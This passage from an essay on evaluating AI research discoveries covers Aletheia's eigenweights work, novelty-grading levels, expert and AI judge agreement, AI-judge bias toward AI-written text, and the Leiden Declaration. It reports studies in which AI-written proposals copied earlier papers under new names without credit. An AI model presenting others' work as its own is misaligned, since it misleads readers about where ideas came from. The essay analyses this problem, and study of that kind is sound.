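The solution to problem 1051 is therefore A1, and the eigenweights paper is A2. Eigenweights are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Three mathematicians had computed some examples but did not know how to find all of them. Aletheia found a way using techniques from algebraic combinatorics that the three did not know.

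The team also publishes a "human-AI interaction card" for some papers, which lists who asked for what. The card for the eigenweights paper lists three requests, one for each of three families of symmetry groups, and three correct solutions. The card for a later generalisation of problem 1051 shows that people asked for an interesting generalisation, weakened one of its assumptions and completed the proof, so the paper is C2.

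The number mixes novelty with importance. Levels 0 and 1 measure how new the work is, but Level 4 measures its influence. Problem 935 is in the table even though the same paper lists its solution as a rediscovery, so a grade of A0 doesn't show whether the result was already known. Level 2 is also very wide, because the team wanted it to include most papers that professional mathematicians write. In March 2026 the team knew of no autonomous result close to Level 3, but the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May would presumably qualify.

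*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) grades only autonomy. Even at its highest level, "AI as Research Associate", a person sets the direction by providing an idea and a plan, and the agent then works on them for hours or days.

### Experts who went looking for the source

Experts can call an idea novel simply because they did not look for its source. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts in natural language processing judged AI-written research proposals to be more novel than human ones. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts in the same field to assume that each AI-written document copied earlier work, and to find that work.

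The experts examined 50 AI-written documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with the earlier study's code and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were examples that two earlier projects had showcased. A score of 5 meant the method matched one or two existing papers part for part, and a 4 meant a significant portion came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed source papers and adjusted the scores based on their replies. After this check, 12 documents (24%) scored 4 or 5. The share was 36% if we include cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source's authors.

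One of the showcased proposals described a way to measure how uncertain a language model is. Each part corresponded to a part of a 2023 paper but had a new name. For example, the proposal called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the overlap.

The study included no human-written proposals, so we don't know how often the same search would have found copying in those. Experts who expect copying may also overestimate it, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. A score of 4 means combining existing work without credit rather than recall, and only 14% of the documents had a confirmed 5. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

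Software was a poor substitute for the experts. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Two AI models recognised the copying 89% of the time when given a copy and its source together. When they first had to find the source with an academic search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 51% of cases and GPT-4o in 69%. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin detected none of the 36 copies it received.

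### How often two experts agree

Experts agree fairly well on whether a proof is correct. When Aletheia answered six of First Proof's questions in February 2026, the experts who read the answers were unanimous on five. On the sixth, five of seven experts called the proof correct.

They agree less about novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts compared research questions by how non-obvious they were, and two experts agreed 60% of the time. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas, with ties allowed, and two raters gave the same verdict in only 44% of cases. In about 46% of cases, one rater chose an idea and the other called a tie, and in only 10% the two raters preferred different ideas.

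Discussion can make expert ratings more reliable. Baig, Joren and Benton measured its effect while building *TASTE*, a test, published in August 2026, of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The scores measure a proposal's overall quality and not its novelty alone, but unreliable judges are a problem for both.

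Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, the figure was 68%, counting only judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident. The researcher and colleague had not taken part in the same discussion, so they had not simply persuaded each other.

A simple model shows what such figures imply. Suppose that one proposal really is better and that each researcher independently picks it with probability $q$. Two researchers then agree with probability

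$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 53% corresponds to each expert being right with a probability $q$ of about 0.62, and agreement of 68% to a $q$ of 0.8. Individual experts can therefore be right more often than they agree, and a majority of several experts would be right even more often. But this calculation assumes that there is a right answer, which is doubtful for some questions of novelty.

### AI models as judges

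The *TASTE* benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, which Baig and colleagues chose because one researcher had a clear and confident preference. They estimate that another experienced researcher would match that preference 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

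Results on novelty itself conflict. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared three AI judges with scientists' own ratings of research ideas. No judge's correlation with the scientists exceeded 0.35 on any dimension, so each judge's ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. Human raters are inconsistent too, which makes these correlations less poor than they sound. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which two human reviewers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.41.

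In that paper's test, an AI judge scored the novelty of research ideas from 1 to 10. Its scores differed from the experts' by 1.70 points on average, while the experts differed from one another by 1.73. But the test compared the judge with the experts' combined score, in which some of their individual errors cancel out. A judge exactly as reliable as one expert should be about 13% closer to the average of two experts than they are to each other, or about 1.50 points away. The AI judge therefore seems somewhat less reliable than an expert.

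*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports the best result for an AI judge. GPT-5.5 compared ten pairs of research reports and matched 68% of 50 individual expert judgments, more often than two experts matched each other. With so few pairs, the true figure could be from 54% to 80%. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, agreement between people and AI judges about non-obviousness was as low as 22%.

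One possible explanation is that AI judges favour AI-written text. GPT-5.5 compared only AI-written reports, so this bias could not affect the outcome. In the study with 22% agreement, the AI judges tended to break ties in favour of model-written questions. The experts thought many of those questions imitated the form of a research gap but were not very original.

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, found the same bias in physics. They collected 32 one-page project plans, eight by people and 24 by AI models, and hid who had written them. Four human reviewers gave both kinds about 3.5 out of 5 on average. Two AI reviewers scored the AI-written plans about a point higher than the human ones and correctly guessed the origin of all 32. The reviewers scored clarity, methods, resources and feasibility,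 not novelty, but a judge with this bias could not fairly compare a model's discovery with a person's.

AI judges also rarely give extreme scores. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models on 1,381 research ideas that experts had rated from 1 to 5 for novelty, and the models' scores clustered heavily in the middle of the scale. This is a problem when looking for discoveries, because the ideas that matter most are the rare ones that deserve a 5. Until AI judges improve, their novelty ratings are best used to decide which ideas an expert should read first.

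### Is recombination discovery?

Some people deny that a new combination of known ideas counts as discovery, so better judges would not settle every dispute. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) describes one account in which language models reason from what they have read to new knowledge, and another in which they "reproduce, recombine, and re-emit the work of others" and present it as their own. Mossel argues that the same lemma can support either account, depending on whether a near-duplicate is in the training data.

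Outsiders can't search that data, so Mossel considers the claim that models reason unfalsifiable at present, and therefore unscientific in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense. To make it testable, Mossel asks developers to publish the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself and a full record of the conversation behind each discovery. Mossel also describes how earlier work can go uncredited without anyone lying, when a model reports that it could not find a result in the literature and its user then declares the result new.

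The usual reply is that people recombine too. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that mathematicians mostly advance by trying new combinations of the tools they have, and occasionally get stuck and invent a new concept. John Napier, for instance, was tired of long multiplications and devised logarithms, which replace them with additions. A definition of discovery that excludes recombination would also exclude most of the mathematics people do between such inventions.

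Testing models on new theorems could separate these positions, because models that only retrieve should fail on theorems whose proofs were unpublished when they were trained. Mossel suggests a similar comparison between older and newly derived knowledge. Newer theorems may be harder, but a later model's scores can correct for that. In an invented example, a model solves 70% of a set of old theorems and 40% of a set published after its training cutoff. A later model, trained on both sets, solves 80% and 75%. The score rose 10 points on the old theorems and 35 on the new ones, so exposure to the new proofs may account for the extra 25 points. The first model had not read those proofs, so it can't have solved 40% of the new theorems by recalling them.

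GPT-6 Astra's seven correct proofs in First Proof are hard to explain by retrieval alone, so Mossel's claim that the question is undecidable goes too far for models in general. The claim is much more convincing for individual results. For example, readers could trace First Proof's Möbius band solutions mainly because two of the solutions had kept Schwartz's labels.

To find out whether models recombine more than people do, researchers could collect human and AI proofs of comparable results, hide who wrote them, and ask experts to try to trace each step to an earlier source. If the experts traced as much of the human proofs as of the AI ones, critics could not dismiss the AI results as recombination without also dismissing the human results. The critics would have a good case if the human proofs regularly contained steps that nobody could trace and the AI proofs did not. Gupta and Pruthi's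 study would have been much more informative with a human control group like this.

### Who asks the question

A model could pass all these tests without ever producing an interesting question. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving results, but they don't yet know how to test a model's ability to find them.

Testing only whether a model can solve a problem can miss the new concepts that come from working on it. For example, mathematicians looked for a formula for the roots of a general equation of degree five, like the ones they had for lower degrees, but none exists. On a test of whether the formula exists, "no" would get full marks. Aenugu notes, however, that work on this question helped lead to the concept of a group, which mathematicians now use in many other fields.

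*IdeaTaste* (2026) is an attempt to measure the choice of research direction. Six language models received the scientific literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas. The test scored each model by how closely its proposals resembled what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the published work, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

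Measuring originality by resemblance to what people did would give a low score to a proposal for something everyone overlooked and a high score to a safe guess about what will be popular next year. To check for this problem, the study had experts compare AI proposals with the human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals that matched no human paper's ideas were rated worst, so most of them were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. But experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, and a few years of further research would be a fairer test.

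Other evidence is weaker. *Can LLMs Write Mathematics Papers?* (2025) asked four models from that year to write a short research paper and found only a limited ability to form new questions. The assignment was narrow, though, and the models are now old. Aenugu cites a 2026 experiment that tested whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, could invent the concept of zero. It could not, although it learned the concept quickly from a few examples. Because GPT-2 is so old, its failure is little evidence about current models.

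*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests applying to mathematics the historical-cutoff test that others have tried in physics. Applied to definitions, the test would show whether a model invents concepts that later proved useful. The paper also describes a hypothetical "MathZero" that would start from the foundations alone and have to rediscover the rest. Such a system might produce its own mathematics that is correct but uninteresting to people, and someone would still have to judge which of its concepts were worth having.

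### One problem, two proofs, one model

In July 2026, two research efforts used the same model on the same open problem in unclonable encryption and submitted their papers about three hours apart. Unclonable encryption encodes a message in a quantum state so that a thief can't split it into two copies that both reveal the message once the key is known. Earlier schemes were inefficient or relied on unproven assumptions, and both papers gave an efficient scheme without such assumptions.

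Hall describes the work in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT who had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier, let GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra work in two-hour stretches, checking its progress after each and redirecting it when necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, of the University of California, ran the model inside a custom system that helps it pursue and criticise possible solutions. Both papers credit the model with the core ideas.

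Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same talk earlier that month, which makes the timing less of a coincidence. The model succeeded twice with different human guidance, so it is less likely that either success came from a lucky hint by the user. Its success rate is still unknown, because other people may have tried the problem and not reported their failures. Ananth says that the first thing people now do with an open problem is "to see if GPT solves it".

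The second success also adds very little evidence that the idea was new, because both runs used the same model and so share the same training data. If an unnoticed paper contained the main idea, both runs could have drawn on it. When two people reach the same result separately, by contrast, each is a partial check on whether the other copied it.

The case also makes it hard to say what the researchers deserve credit for, since either paper would probably have appeared without the other's authors. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving credit only for what standard AI tools can't reproduce, such as the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or responsibility for the result. Work the tools can reproduce would earn no credit, even if a person did it by hand. Under this rule the researchers would mainly get credit for checking, refining and taking responsibility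 for the proofs, because the question came from a talk and the modern framework for it came from Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord in 2019.

Guo's rule is a useful way to evaluate people, but it can't measure how new a result is. The encryption scheme is equally new to the field whether one group or fifty could have obtained it from the same model. The rule also needs a cutoff date. Each new model can reproduce more than the last, and a paper should not lose merit because of tools that did not exist when its author wrote it.

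### What the Leiden Declaration asks

In June 2026 a group of mathematicians and other scholars warned in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that AI models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. First Proof's referees found the same problem.

The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the automated tools they use and to take full responsibility for the correctness of their papers and the completeness of their citations. It also asks them to actively look for the sources that made a new result possible, and to say so in the paper if they can't establish proper attribution. It warns that researchers may come to favour questions because AI can handle them rather than because experts consider them important.

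More controversially, the declaration holds that credit belongs to people, not automated systems. Feng and colleagues apply a similar principle to authorship because only a person can be accountable for a paper. But Bloom credits GPT-5.4 Pro with solving Erdős problem 1196, and both encryption papers attribute their core ideas to the model. These practices are compatible if authors separate responsibility for a paper from the origin of its ideas. A reader who wants to know whether a model discovered something needs an honest record of where the ideas came from, including any unsuccessful search for a source.
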